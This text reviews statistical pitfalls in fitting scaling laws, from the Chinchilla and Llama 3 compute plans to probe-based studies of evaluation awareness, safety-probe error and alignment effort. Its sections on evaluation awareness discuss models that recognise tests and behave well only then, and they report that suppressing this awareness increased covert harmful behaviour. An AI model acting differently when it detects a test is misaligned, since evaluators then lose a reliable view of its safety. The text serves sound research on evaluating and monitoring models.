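This assumes that the tested sizes are centred on the best one, which the researcher does not yet know. If they are centred elsewhere, the estimate is wrong even when α = β, because a symmetric valley is still not exactly a parabola, and the mismatch grows away from its lowest point. In the simulations, the estimate shifted towards the middle of the tested range. When that middle was at three times the best token count, the method overestimated the best token count by 2.6% with r = 8 and by 4.0% with r = 2. Narrowing the range reduces the error from unequal exponents but increases the error from a misplaced centre.

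A constant misplacement of the centre again leaves the exponent intact. If the centre drifts as budgets grow, the exponent is wrong too, and the error increases with extrapolation. Czech and colleagues simulated a centre that was correct at the smallest budget and drifted to three times the best token count at the largest, then extrapolated to 1,000 times the largest budget. The recommended number of tokens was 7% too high for the Chinchilla exponents with r = 8, and 35% too high for the more unequal exponents with r = 2. The two kinds of error can also cancel, but a researcher cannot rely on that.

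### The cost for Llama 3

Meta planned its Llama 3 models with the parabola method. Czech and colleagues recovered the individual runs from Meta's published figure, repeated the fit and got the same data exponent as Meta, 0.537. They then fitted the full Chinchilla surface to the same runs. At 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the budget of the largest Llama 3 model, the estimated optimal token count was about 60% higher with the parabola method than with the surface fit.

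They priced the difference by calculating how much less compute would have reached the same loss with the best split. They estimated the waste at 6.5% of the budget, or about $1.4 million, with a 90% interval of $412,000 to $2.9 million. The dollar figures assume $2 per hour for each H100 chip and 50% utilization. The estimate also assumes the surface fit is correct, and nobody has trained a second model of that size to check.

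Unequal exponents explain little of this waste, since the Llama 3 exponents are nearly equal. When Czech and colleagues simulated runs from the fitted Llama 3 surface with a narrow, drifting range of sizes, the waste was only 0.2%, so most of the 6.5% comes from the actual runs, including where Meta placed them.

Better data selection removes most of this error. One filter discards runs far out on one side of a valley, so that the rest are roughly centred. Another drops any budget whose runs don't curve upwards clearly enough to locate a minimum. After filtering, the parabola method and the surface fit gave nearly the same recommendation for Llama 3. On the recovered Chinchilla runs, filtering cut the estimated share of wasted compute from 37.9% to 12.5%, which is still a lot.

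### Variable projection

The surface fit avoids the parabola's bias but has a reputation for being unstable. Czech and colleagues make it easier with variable projection, which uses the fact that only two of the five constants are hard to find. Once α and β have values, N^(−α) and D^(−β) are just known numbers for each run, and the formula is linear in E, A and B. The procedure is:

1. Set up a grid of 32 values of α by 32 values of β.
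2. For each pair, solve for E, A and B by least squares, allowing no negative values.
3. Start from the pair with the smallest squared error and refine α and β with a local search, solving for the other three constants again at each step.

The grid has 1,024 points. Spread over all five constants, the same number would allow only four values of each.

Searching in two dimensions also makes the optimizer less likely to stop early. In one of the simulated data sets, the misfit curved about 350 billion times more sharply in its steepest direction than in its flattest. The flattest directions were almost entirely changes in A and B, so an optimizer can settle the exponents and then stop with A and B still wrong, because further steps barely reduce the misfit. With only α and β to search, the ratio of curvatures was about 11.

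Czech and colleagues compared the methods on noisy simulated data with unequal exponents and a drifting centre. Over 9,216 fits each, the worst error in a was 716% for the parabola method, 44% for the surface fit with the Chinchilla paper's objective and many starting points, and 34% for variable projection. A surface fit from a single random starting point was off by as much as 296%. Some of the data sets had only eight runs. The surface fit with many starting points was typically about as accurate as variable projection.

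The parabola method has no bias when the exponents are equal and the centring is perfect, but even then its estimates had about eight times the variance of those from the other two methods. A researcher would need roughly eight times as many runs to get the same precision.

Variable projection finds the best constants for a given formula, but it can't show that the formula is right. Different constants can still fit the data almost equally well and give different forecasts. Because the method minimises squared errors, it doesn't downweight outliers, so runs like the five that Besiroglu and colleagues set aside would need attention before fitting.

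### What papers report about their fits

Errors like these are hard to find if a paper doesn't explain how its authors fitted the curve. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 45 fitted a power law, but only 28 described the curve fitting, 19 shared analysis code, and 17 provided the measured scores or model checkpoints.

Li and colleagues also refitted scaling laws to three sets of runs, changing one decision at a time. They used the recovered Chinchilla data, the runs from *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, and runs of their own models, which had 12 million to one billion parameters. On the Chinchilla data, a search that started from the originally published constants ended almost exactly where it began, while a search from 4,500 starting points found a better fit with different constants. In their experience, most optimizers move the constants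 only a short way from the starting values, so a refit that starts from incorrect constants can end close to them.

The choice of runs could determine the best ratio of tokens to parameters that the fit produced. When Li and colleagues kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the fitted law gave a best ratio below 18 for budgets above 10²² operations. When they kept only runs with at least 22, it gave a best ratio above 22. A team that tests only ratios it already believes in may therefore see its belief confirmed. The formula that Kaplan and colleagues used in 2020 did even worse, because every version Li and colleagues tried implied that the best amount of training data was a single data point.

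Switching between four fitting objectives changed the results less, though the recommended sizes still varied widely. Most optimizers gave similar results, but the exceptions followed no obvious pattern.

Their checklist asks researchers to report four groups of decisions:

- **The law:** its formula, its variables, the constants to fit and any assumptions about how the variables interact.
- **Training:** the number and sizes of the models, the data, the settings, and how the researchers counted parameters and compute.
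- **Measurement:** the metric, the test data, the checkpoints used and any smoothing or interpolation.
- **Fitting:** the objective, the optimizer and its settings, the starting values, any dropped points and how the researchers checked the law.

Following the checklist would probably not have exposed the Chinchilla error. Hoffmann and colleagues reported their objective, optimizer and starting values, and their description was sound. The mistake was in their unreleased code, and it was found only because a figure preserved the losses. The checklist would be more useful if it also included running the fitting code on simulated data from a known law and checking that the code recovers the constants and gives intervals of the right width.

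Li and colleagues also suggest splitting the problem into smaller fits for stability, and give the parabola method as an example. Czech and colleagues later found that method both biased and less precise, which counts against the example. Variable projection also splits the problem, but it keeps the Chinchilla formula instead of approximating it.

### The same faults in safety data

Fitting a straight line to log failure rates has an exact solution, so there is no optimizer that could stop early. Early stopping becomes a risk again if a researcher adds a floor or uses a likelihood fit, and it is much harder to notice with so few noisy points.

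In the five-model example, suppose faulty software returns an exponent of 0.20 instead of 0.25, but the curve still passes through the middle model's true rate. The curve then predicts 56 failures for the smallest model instead of 64, and 18 for the largest instead of 16. Neither difference is much more than one standard error, but the forecast failure rate for the sixth model is 0.026 instead of 0.020. Five failure rates would not reveal this error, although the 240 recovered losses were precise enough to reveal the Chinchilla one.

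The check that Besiroglu and colleagues applied to the published interval works at any scale. In the five-model example, with 400 items per model, sampling noise alone gives the exponent a 95% interval of about ±0.08. Narrowing that to ±0.01 would take about 28,000 items per model, so a paper that reported ±0.01 from 400 items per model would almost certainly contain a mistake.

Variable projection is even simpler for a failure rate or probe error with a floor, y = E + A/N^α. The researcher tries a range of values for α and solves exactly for E and A at each one. Plotting the misfit against α then shows which exponents fit the data about equally well. A likelihood fit has no such exact solution, but the researcher can still fix α at each value and optimize the other parameters.

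Fitting a parabola can cause the same problem outside compute planning. If a probe's score peaks near a model's last layer, a parabola fitted across all the layers covers a range centred far from the peak and may put the peak in the wrong place. If the peak moves closer to the last layer as models grow, the error will also change with model size.

Sharing the data is also far easier for a small safety study. If the study tests five models, anyone can repeat the fit from a five-row table of failures and item counts.

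## A disputed power law for evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that signs of this awareness rose from 1–2% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning, and that suppressing it made covert harmful behaviour more common. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

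If evaluation awareness followed a known curve, evaluators could forecast the model size at which their tests would stop being informative. In September 2025, *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* reported "clear power-law scaling" across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. Nine months later, Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models with nearly the same method and found no power law.

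### The measurement and the claim

The method comes from Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, who had applied it to a single 70-billion-parameter model. It has three steps:

1. Show the model 203 short entries, such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", each with an answer that fits a test and one that fits real use. At every layer, the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer gives a direction, which serves as the probe.
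2. Run the model on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), half of them labelled as tests and half as ordinary use. Score each prompt by how far its activations point along the probe direction, averaged over its tokens.
3. Calculate the AUROC at every layer and keep the best layer.

*Evaluation awareness scales predictably in open weights*, a forum post by Chaudhary, Su and colleagues about the 2025 study, plots the distance of the best AUROC from 0.5 against model size on a log scale, with a smoothed trend line. The post reports no exponent, confidence interval or comparison with another curve.

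The number of models is also unclear. The paper names only ten in the four families it plots: five sizes of Gemma 3, two of Llama 3.1, and three models from Phi-3 and GPT-OSS. The other five may be Qwen 2.5 models, which the researchers tested and then left out.

To get from this plot to a scaling law for evaluation awareness, one has to accept five premises:

1. The score measures awareness of being tested.
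2. The score means the same thing at every model size.
3. One curve can describe models from different families.
4. The researchers had a good reason to leave out Qwen.
5. The curve is a power law.

### Awareness or prompt format

Test prompts differ from ordinary ones in ways that have little to do with being tested. On SAD, Nguyen and colleagues' probe reached an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone, 0.598 for the number of special characters, and 0.517 for a random direction. The probe therefore uses more than length or special characters alone, but it could still be responding to a combination of such cues.

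In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat, then rewrote chat prompts in the format of benchmark questions. The probes classified 94.5% of the rewritten prompts as tests. When the training data included both kinds of prompt in both formats, they classified only 7.2% as tests. The result doesn't transfer directly to the scaling study because these probes were trained on benchmark questions, not on the 203 contrastive entries.

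*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) provides a closer test by applying contrastive probes to both SAD and Devbunova's prompts, which vary format and purpose separately. For the instruction-tuned (chat) versions of Gemma 3 with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters, the best AUROC on SAD rose from 0.680 to 0.755 to 0.810. On Devbunova's prompts, the scores were 0.745, 0.673 and 0.728. With format controlled, the probes still scored above chance, but their scores no longer increased with model size.

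A high probe score is also a weak predictor of what a model will do. In six models of 7 to 49 billion parameters, Heidari and colleagues found a correlation below 0.19 between a prompt's probe score and how strongly the model's answer showed awareness of a test. Shifting the activations along the probe direction made models mention being tested more often, so the direction has some connection to awareness. But the score measures only how well one direction separates two sets of prompts.

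### Comparing scores across sizes

The biases from folding AUROC around 0.5 and keeping the best layer, described in the section on measurement bias, probably don't explain the reported trend. Both inflate weak signals the most, so if small models really have weaker signals, correcting the scores would make the trend steeper.

Folding causes more trouble when a strong signal points the wrong way. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026), a follow-up co-written by one of the original researchers, lists the AUROC at every layer of six models. In one model, the AUROC ranges from 0.22 to 0.73. Its folded score of 0.28 comes from layers that rank the prompts backwards, while its highest AUROC is only 0.23 above chance.

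Singh and Chaudhary label this model Phi-3-Medium, but they list 47 layers for it, the number Nayan and colleagues give for Gemma 3 12B. The columns for the two models may therefore be swapped. If they are, the folded scores for Gemma 3 with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters are 0.12, 0.25 and 0.28. Without folding, they are 0.11, 0.25 and 0.23, so the scores stop rising at 4 billion parameters.

Manek warns against reading a fixed meaning into the sign, because the probe direction comes from activations at the answer while the scores average over the whole prompt. This makes the folded score a reasonable measure of separation, but it also makes the score harder to call "awareness", because the same direction can point towards tests in one layer and away from them in the next.

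The score also depends on how the prompt is formatted. Chaudhary and colleagues tried three chat templates, the markup that surrounds a user's message, on GPT-OSS-20B and got substantially different scores. They used the developer's default for every model, which is sensible, but the defaults may not be equally favourable. Nayan and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with their "thinking" mode on and off, using the same weights in both modes. Switching it on lowered the AUROC of the 1.7-billion-parameter model from 0.750 to 0.700 and raised that of the 8-billion-parameter model from 0.727 to 0.778.

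### Pooling a few sizes from many families

A single line fitted to several model families combines two slopes, one within families and one between them:

pooled slope = w·(slope within families) + (1 − w)·(slope between families)

Here w is the share of the variation in log size that lies within families. If each family covers a narrow range of sizes, w is small and the line mostly reflects differences between developers.

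Suppose three developers each release two models:

| Family | Sizes (billions) | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 0.10 and 0.09 |
| B | 8 and 16 | 0.20 and 0.18 |
| C | 64 and 128 | 0.40 and 0.36 |

In every family, the larger model scores 10% lower, which corresponds to an exponent of −0.15. A line fitted to all six models on log-log axes has an exponent of +0.31 and an R² of 0.92. Only 4% of the variation in log size is within families, so the falling scores there hardly affect the fit. Across families, larger models might score higher simply because their developers used different training data.

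Manek argues that the 2025 study had this weakness because it typically covered only one or two sizes per family. Gemma 3 is an exception, with five sizes. It accounts for more than half of the variation in log size among the ten named models, so the pooled trend depends heavily on it. The largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, did not follow the trend. Chaudhary and colleagues call it an outlier and suggest that safety training might have suppressed the signal, but acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for this.

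The other families provide little independent support for the power law. Two sizes of Llama can show a rise or a fall but not the shape of a curve, and a family with one model can't show any trend. The largest model in the plot is a Llama and the smallest is a Gemma, so the change from one end of the curve to the other also reflects differences between the two families other than size.

### Leaving out Qwen

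The original plan included Qwen 2.5, and the abstract of the forum post still describes a study of "models of varying sizes from the Qwen and LLaMA families". The smaller Qwen models had unusually high scores, with peaks in late layers, and the scores did not rise with size. Chaudhary and colleagues moved the Qwen results from the main analysis to an appendix, citing earlier reports of benchmark contamination (test questions in the training data) and of odd reasoning in Qwen models.

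*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), one of those reports, gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a public mathematics test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer mathematics test, Qwen's figure was zero. This is strong evidence that Qwen had seen particular mathematics problems, but it is not evidence about SAD.

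Manek checked SAD directly for contamination in two ways. In the first, each model was given the opening 60% of each of 50 questions and had to write the rest. The overlap with the real endings was low for all 11 models, between 0.11 and 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Qwen's was no higher than the others'. The second check compared how predictable 100 of the test questions and 100 similar questions were to each model. The test questions were less predictable for all the models, whereas contamination should make them more predictable.

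The completion check is good evidence against word-for-word memorisation. The predictability check is weaker because it assumes that, without contamination, the two sets of questions would be equally predictable. The test questions were three to six times as hard for Gemma 2 to predict, which suggests that this assumption is wrong. Neither check rules out that Qwen was trained on a lot of general text about AI testing. But contamination doesn't obviously explain why small Qwen models would score higher than large ones, since larger models usually memorise more.

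The exclusion was also inconsistent. Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen 2.5 32B out of the plot but kept Gemma 3 27B, even though they noted that both models had their highest scores in very early layers and suggested that this might have the same cause in both families.

Removing a family after seeing its results makes a trend much more likely to appear by chance. Suppose size had no effect, and scores in each of the four families tested at more than one size, including Qwen, were equally likely to rise or fall. Scores would rise in all four families 6% of the time, but in at least three 31% of the time. The usual safeguard is to set the exclusion rule before looking at the scores, apply it to every family, and report the fit with and without the excluded models. Publishing the Qwen results in an appendix was a partial substitute because it let readers see that the trend was not universal.

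### A power law with a ceiling

AUROC cannot exceed 1, so its distance from 0.5 cannot exceed 0.5. A rising power law has no upper limit, so it eventually predicts an impossible score.

Singh and Chaudhary's scores for Gemma 3 1B give a distance of 0.12, and Nguyen and colleagues' probe on Llama 3.3 70B gives 0.316. The power law through these two points has an exponent of 0.23 and passes 0.5 at about 520 billion parameters, only 7.5 times the size of the larger model.

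Other curves through the same two points stay within the limits for longer, or always. One option is to convert AUROC to d, the gap between the average scores of the two kinds of prompt, measured in standard deviations:

d = √2·Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and the formula assumes that both sets of scores are normally distributed with equal variance. Because d has no upper limit, it can follow a power law without AUROC ever exceeding 1.

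| Curve through the two points | AUROC at 10 billion | AUROC at 700 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Power law in the distance from 0.5 | 0.70 | 1.03 |
| Logarithm in the distance from 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Power law in d | 0.71 | 0.95 |

At 10 billion parameters, the three predictions differ by about one standard error of a single AUROC. Ten scattered points would hardly distinguish the three curves, and drawing a smoothed trend line does not test any of them. Even a consistent rise would therefore have shown only that the score increases with size, not that it follows a power law.

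### What Manek's scores can show

Manek published the best AUROC for every model:

| Family | Sizes (billions) | Best AUROC, in order of size |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 0.711, 0.791, 0.792, 0.690, 0.754, 0.730 |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 0.756, 0.660, 0.586 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1, 3 | 0.873, 0.694 |

With 200 prompts of each kind, the standard error is about 0.025 for each AUROC and about 0.035 for the difference between two independent scores. Qwen's fall from 0.792 at 3 billion parameters to 0.690 at 7 billion is nearly three standard errors of the difference. The recovery at 14 billion is less than two standard errors and the dip at 32 billion is less than one, so either could be noise.

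The fall at 7 billion is also the largest of the 15 pairwise gaps among the six models, so it is less surprising than it looks. But the six scores together vary more than we would expect from sampling noise alone (p ≈ 0.015). A straight line fitted to them falls by 0.01 for each tenfold increase in model size, with a standard error of 0.03. Qwen 2.5 therefore shows no clear trend with size, and the data do not establish the particular zigzag that Manek describes.

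Gemma 2's decline from 0.756 to 0.586 is more than four standard errors and Llama 3.2's is more than five, so sampling noise cannot explain either. But each model has only one score, and the standard error covers only the choice of prompts. Differences in templates or software could add several hundredths of error.

Manek also tested different versions of the models, so falling scores in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 do not contradict rising scores in Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. Qwen 2.5 is the only family in both studies, and its results agree: small models score high, their scores peak in late layers, and scores don't rise steadily with size.

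The two studies also used slightly different scores. Manek took the highest AUROC of any layer rather than the largest distance from 0.5, and so would have missed a layer that ranked the prompts strongly backwards. This matters most for Gemma 2 27B, whose AUROC of 0.586 is not far above the 0.55 to 0.57 that the best of many layers would reach by chance. The model might have had a much stronger reversed signal in another layer.

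### Later replications

Nayan and colleagues ran the same kind of probe on 35 models, again choosing the best layer on the test prompts. Some of their results closely match the earlier ones. For example, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 models scored 0.860 and 0.696, compared with Manek's 0.873 and 0.694.

Nayan and colleagues did not replicate Manek's result for Gemma 2. They got 0.687 for the instruction-tuned model with 2 billion parameters and 0.707 for the one with 9 billion, which is a slight rise, whereas Manek found a fall. They also found the best layer of the 9-billion-parameter model near the start, at layer 4 of 41, while Manek found it near the end. This casts doubt, at least for Gemma 2, on Manek's other main claim, that the signal moves from late layers to early ones as models grow.

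The rise in Gemma 3 has more support. Singh and Chaudhary found higher scores at 4 billion parameters than at 1 billion. Nayan and colleagues found the same, and a further rise at 12 billion. But their scores for the base versions, which have had no instruction tuning, were 0.761, 0.773 and 0.696 at those three sizes. Five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, showed no steady trend in either mode.

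Nayan and colleagues also asked 37 models directly whether a conversation came from a test. The AUROC of their answers rose by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size, while instruction tuning added 0.05 to 0.17 within a family. The size estimate again comes from pooling models, this time across seven families.

The 2025 study and Manek's support the claim that a simple probe can separate SAD's test prompts from its ordinary ones in many open models, and that the best score varies widely between families. They do not support a common exponent or a forecast for models larger than those tested. The score plausibly rises with size in instruction-tuned Gemma 3 up to 12 billion parameters, although the rise may reflect sensitivity to prompt format. Heidari and colleagues nevertheless cite the scaling result as a reason to expect evaluation awareness to persist. Hobbhahn's figures are better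 evidence for that concern because they are based on how frontier models behave during tests, but those models were trained differently, so the figures do not isolate the effect of size.

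## Scaling laws for safety probes and for alignment effort

Two studies from October 2026 avoid several weaknesses of the work on evaluation awareness. Wu and Wei measured how safety probes improve with model size, using many more models and test items, and checked their formulas by predicting how well probes would work on larger models. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) measured how much training it takes to correct unsafe behaviour at different model sizes, and preregistered the main analyses.

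### Two laws for probe error

A probe's error can follow a scaling law only if the task is hard enough for the error to keep falling. Wu and Wei found that word counts alone separated the two classes on 14 public safety datasets with an AUROC of 0.70 to 1.00. A probe reached 0.90 on seven of them with only 32 labelled examples. They therefore built six harder datasets, each with up to a million labels, from pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. One pairs true statements with false ones, and the others cover sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false claim), policy violations, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in data that a model reads).

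They probed 20 base models from five families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe with three seeds and tested it on 36,000 items. Their main probe reads every layer at every token, and a simpler one reads a single layer at the last token.

For the seven sizes of Qwen2.5 on the true-or-false dataset, the all-layer probe's error (1 − AUROC) fell from 0.18 to 0.056. The fitted law is

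E(N) = 0.15·N^(−0.22)

with N in billions of parameters and a standard error of 0.02 for the exponent. Each doubling of model size lowers the error by about 14%, and no model's error is more than 0.012 from the line.

These errors are for a million labels. With fewer labels the error is higher, and Wu and Wei describe its fall from chance (0.5) by

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N))·B/(B + D·√N)

where D is the number of labels and B is 3,400 for Qwen2.5. The fraction at the end is the share of the distance from chance to E(N) that still remains. It equals one half when D = B/√N, which is about 4,900 labels for the smallest model and 400 for the largest.

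This label law fits less closely than the size law, with a typical miss of 0.030 over 70 measurements and a largest miss of 0.115. It was still useful for deciding whether to add labels or use a larger model to reach a target error. The test compared these options by model size times number of labels, which ignores the price of labelling. The law gave the correct choice in 33 of 45 cases, compared with 26 for a simple rule that switches to a larger model once extra labels stop helping.

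### How well the exponents are known

The test sets are large, so sampling noise is small. If the items were independent, it would be about 1% of the error for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 2% for the largest. The seven models scatter around the fitted line by roughly 10%, so most of the scatter must have other causes. The items aren't fully independent, because the 36,000 prompt-injection items come from 1,800 pairs of requests, each placed in ten settings. But all the models share them, so an unrepresentative set would mostly shift the line up or down and change its slope much less.

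The three seeds cover only part of the training variation. A seed changes which labelled examples the probe learns from and, for the all-layer probe, their order, but the language model stays the same. Redrawing the seeds gives a 90% interval for the exponent of 0.205 to 0.225. An interval based on the scatter of the seven models is about four times as wide, from 0.18 to 0.26. The wider interval is the relevant one for predicting a new model because it includes differences between the pretrained models.

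The other four families have only two to four sizes each. OLMo-3 has two, so its line passes through both points by construction. Wu and Wei checked how much this matters by refitting the law to every run of neighbouring Qwen2.5 sizes:

| Neighbouring sizes in the fit | Range of fitted exponents |
|---|---|
| 2 | −0.08 to 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.17 to 0.25 |
| All 7 | 0.22 |

The exponents for OLMo-3 (0.17) and Ministral-3 (0.10) are within the range that Qwen2.5 gives over a similarly narrow span, so these data don't show that the families differ. The exponents for Gemma-4 (0.34) and Qwen3.5 (0.41) are outside that range. The direction of the trend is much better supported than any exponent, because the error fell with model size in all 30 combinations of task and family, for both kinds of probe.

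### Predicting the next model

Wu and Wei also fitted the size law to the three or more smallest models in a family and used it to predict the error of the next larger one. They write that they recorded each prediction before measuring the larger model, but don't mention registering the predictions publicly. Of 72 predictions at the largest number of labels, 72% were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% were within 0.05. Across whole learning curves, from 32 to a million labels, only 47% were within 0.02.

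The 72 predictions are not independent. Only three families have the four sizes this test needs, and 48 of the predictions are for Qwen2.5, where each fit reuses all the models from the previous fit.

A margin of 0.02 is also wide when the error is 0.056. On the true-or-false dataset, the fitted law falls by only 0.011 between 32 and 72 billion parameters, so a forecast of no improvement could pass. Wu and Wei address this in an appendix by counting predictions within 25% of the measured error. The law met this standard in 72% of cases, compared with 49% for simply repeating the previous model's error. The 95% interval for the difference is 8 to 39 percentage points, so the law does predict better than this baseline, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

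The law's advantage over assuming no change is clearer in longer extrapolations. Fitted to the three smallest Qwen2.5 models, the law predicted the error at 32 and 72 billion parameters to within 0.02 in 15 of 22 cases, compared with 5 for assuming no change. A line on log-log axes through just two of the small models succeeded in 13 cases. Most of the success therefore comes from assuming a power law, and the third model adds little.

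The laws also need refitting for the post-trained models that developers deploy. Wu and Wei probed the post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 with the last-token probe on the true-or-false dataset. The exponent was similar (0.30, versus 0.27 for the base models at the same number of labels), but the base-model laws overestimated the error in all 56 measurements, by 0.084 on average.

### The square root, the floor and the growing probe

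The √N in the label law comes from fitting a separate halfway point for each Qwen2.5 model. On log-log axes, these points fall with a slope of −0.51 (standard error 0.15). With seven points, the 95% interval runs from about −0.90 to −0.12. For the all-layer probe, the power of N in the label law also varied, from 0.11 to 0.64 across families and from 0.12 to 0.40 across the other five tasks.

In reply to this concern, Wu and Wei show that a single power fitted to all five families is 0.47, and that fixing it at one half fits just as well. The fixed power also predicted held-out measurements about as accurately as a free power in five of six tests. One half is therefore a convenient average rather than a universal constant. For a model 16 times as large, a power of one half implies that a probe needs a quarter as many labels to get halfway, while a power of 0.11 implies about three-quarters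 as many.

The size law has no irreducible error term, so it predicts that probe error approaches zero as models grow. A modest error floor would be hard to detect. A curve with a floor of 0.02, drawn through the errors for the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, differs from the pure power law by less than 5% at the middle size, well within the scatter. At 16 times the largest size, the floor raises the predicted error from 0.029 to 0.036.

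Wu and Wei tested for a floor by fitting two other formulas that include one. The fitted floor was zero on five of the six tasks and at most 0.002 on the sixth. This is some evidence against a large floor, but neither formula levels off at chance when labels are few. Because each fit uses all the measurements, a misfit where labels are few could push the fitted floor to zero.

Wrong test labels would also create a floor, equal to the share of wrong labels if that share is the same in both classes. Wu and Wei suspect that the policy-violation dataset has noisier labels, and it has some of the smallest exponents, down to 0.04 for Gemma-4. Wrong labels may be part of the reason these exponents are so small.

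How they selected the sycophancy items could also flatten a slope. They wanted only facts that every model knows, so they kept those for which the smallest post-trained Qwen2.5 model judged both the true and the false version correctly. About one pair in eight passed. A model that answered at random would pass a quarter of the time, so passing is weak evidence of knowledge. The selection also favours facts that this model happens to judge correctly, which probably lowers its error relative to the larger models.

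The all-layer probe raises a different problem, because it grows with the model. It has 21,504 weights on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 655,360 on the largest, so a larger probe might explain the falling error. Several checks count against this:

- The last-token probe has only 896 to 8,192 weights, yet its error usually falls faster with model size.
- Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network on the same layer barely changed the score.
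- In three pairs of models with equal numbers of layers, the error fell between the smaller and larger model as much as the size law predicts.

Layer width is harder to rule out. When Wu and Wei left out one model at a time and predicted its error, width worked about as well as parameter count, and better on the true-or-false dataset. Width and parameter count rise together in models of ordinary proportions, but the laws might fail for an unusually wide or narrow model.

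### Alignment effort as a power of model size

Canale asks a different question: does it become harder to make models safe as they grow? The framework defines the alignment burden as the amount of some resource, such as training examples or compute, that a given method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target. The proposed law is

B(N) = a·N^α

A positive α here means that the burden grows with model size, whereas in the laws for error rates it means that the error falls. Each exponent applies to one combination of risk, training method and test. The burden could also be defined as the number of failures that a fixed search finds or the capability that a model loses in training, but both of Canale's studies measure only training effort.

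The meaning of the exponent depends on how fast the safety budget grows. If the budget grows in proportion to N, an exponent below 1 means that safety work takes a shrinking share of it, which Canale calls "scaling helps". At 1 the share stays constant, and above 1 the developer accumulates "alignment debt". If the budget is instead a fixed share of training compute, which grows as N² under the Chinchilla rule, the threshold is 2.

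Canale fixed the decision rule in advance, with a margin of 0.1 around the threshold of 1:

- **Scaling helps:** the whole interval for α is below 0.9.
- **Keeps pace:** the whole interval is between 0.9 and 1.1.
- **Alignment debt:** the whole interval is above 1.1.
- **Undetermined:** anything else.

The intervals are wider than ordinary 95% intervals so that they hold for all the risks in a study at once. The full protocol also requires the same verdict from two measures of burden and from both a fixed test and one that gets stronger as the model does. Neither study met this requirement.

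A formula shows how precise the measurements have to be. For m sizes spread evenly on a log scale over R factors of ten, the 95% interval extends on each side by

t·σ/√S, where S = (R·ln 10)²·m(m + 1)/(12(m − 1))

Here σ is the typical scatter of the log burden around the line, and t comes from Student's table with m − 2 degrees of freedom. Five sizes spanning a factor of 100 give a half-width of 0.87σ. Estimating the slope to within ±0.1 therefore requires knowing the burden at each size to about 11% with five sizes, or about 16% with seven.

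For the five-model example, the same method gives an interval of about ±0.14, compared with ±0.08 earlier. The earlier calculation treated the noise as known, but here the researcher has to estimate it from five points, which raises t from 2 to 3.2. All of Canale's own intervals are wider than ±0.1, so a risk with a true exponent of exactly 1 would almost certainly have come out as undetermined.

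### Why sums of power laws bend

Even a precise exponent can mislead if the burden is a sum of several parts that grow at different rates. Suppose

F(N) = Σ aᵣ·N^(αᵣ)

with every aᵣ positive. Let wᵣ be the share of the total that comes from part r at size N. Differentiating ln F with respect to ln N gives the local exponent, which is the slope on log-log axes:

local exponent = Σ wᵣ·αᵣ

This is the average of the separate exponents, weighted by their current shares. As N grows, the fast-growing parts gain share, at the rate

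dwᵣ/d ln N = wᵣ·(αᵣ − local exponent)

Multiplying by αᵣ and adding up the parts gives

d(local exponent)/d ln N = Σ wᵣ·αᵣ² − (Σ wᵣ·αᵣ)² = Var(α)

The right-hand side is the weighted variance of the exponents. It is positive unless they are all equal, so the local exponent can only rise, and it approaches the largest αᵣ.

A least-squares slope is a weighted average of the slopes between neighbouring model sizes. For five evenly spaced sizes, the four weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. The fitted exponent is therefore below the local exponent at the largest model, and the gap widens beyond that size. Canale proves that the fitted line also underestimates F everywhere beyond the data.

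The table shows two parts, with exponents of 0.4 and 1.2, that are equal at a relative size of 1.

| Relative size | Slow part | Fast part | Total | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 15.8 | 18.4 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 15.8 | 3,981 | 3,997 | 1.20 |

A line fitted to five evenly spaced sizes from 0.1 to 10 has a slope of 0.80, which looks like evidence that scaling helps. At a relative size of 1,000, the line predicts a burden of 608, less than a sixth of the true value.

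The same algebra applies to quantities that fall. In the five-model example, suppose half of the smallest model's failures are of a kind that falls as N^(−0.4) and the other half of a kind that falls as N^(−0.1). The fitted exponent is then 0.19, and the forecast failure rate for the sixth model is 0.031, but the true rate is 0.038. A curve with an irreducible error is the special case in which one part has an exponent of zero.

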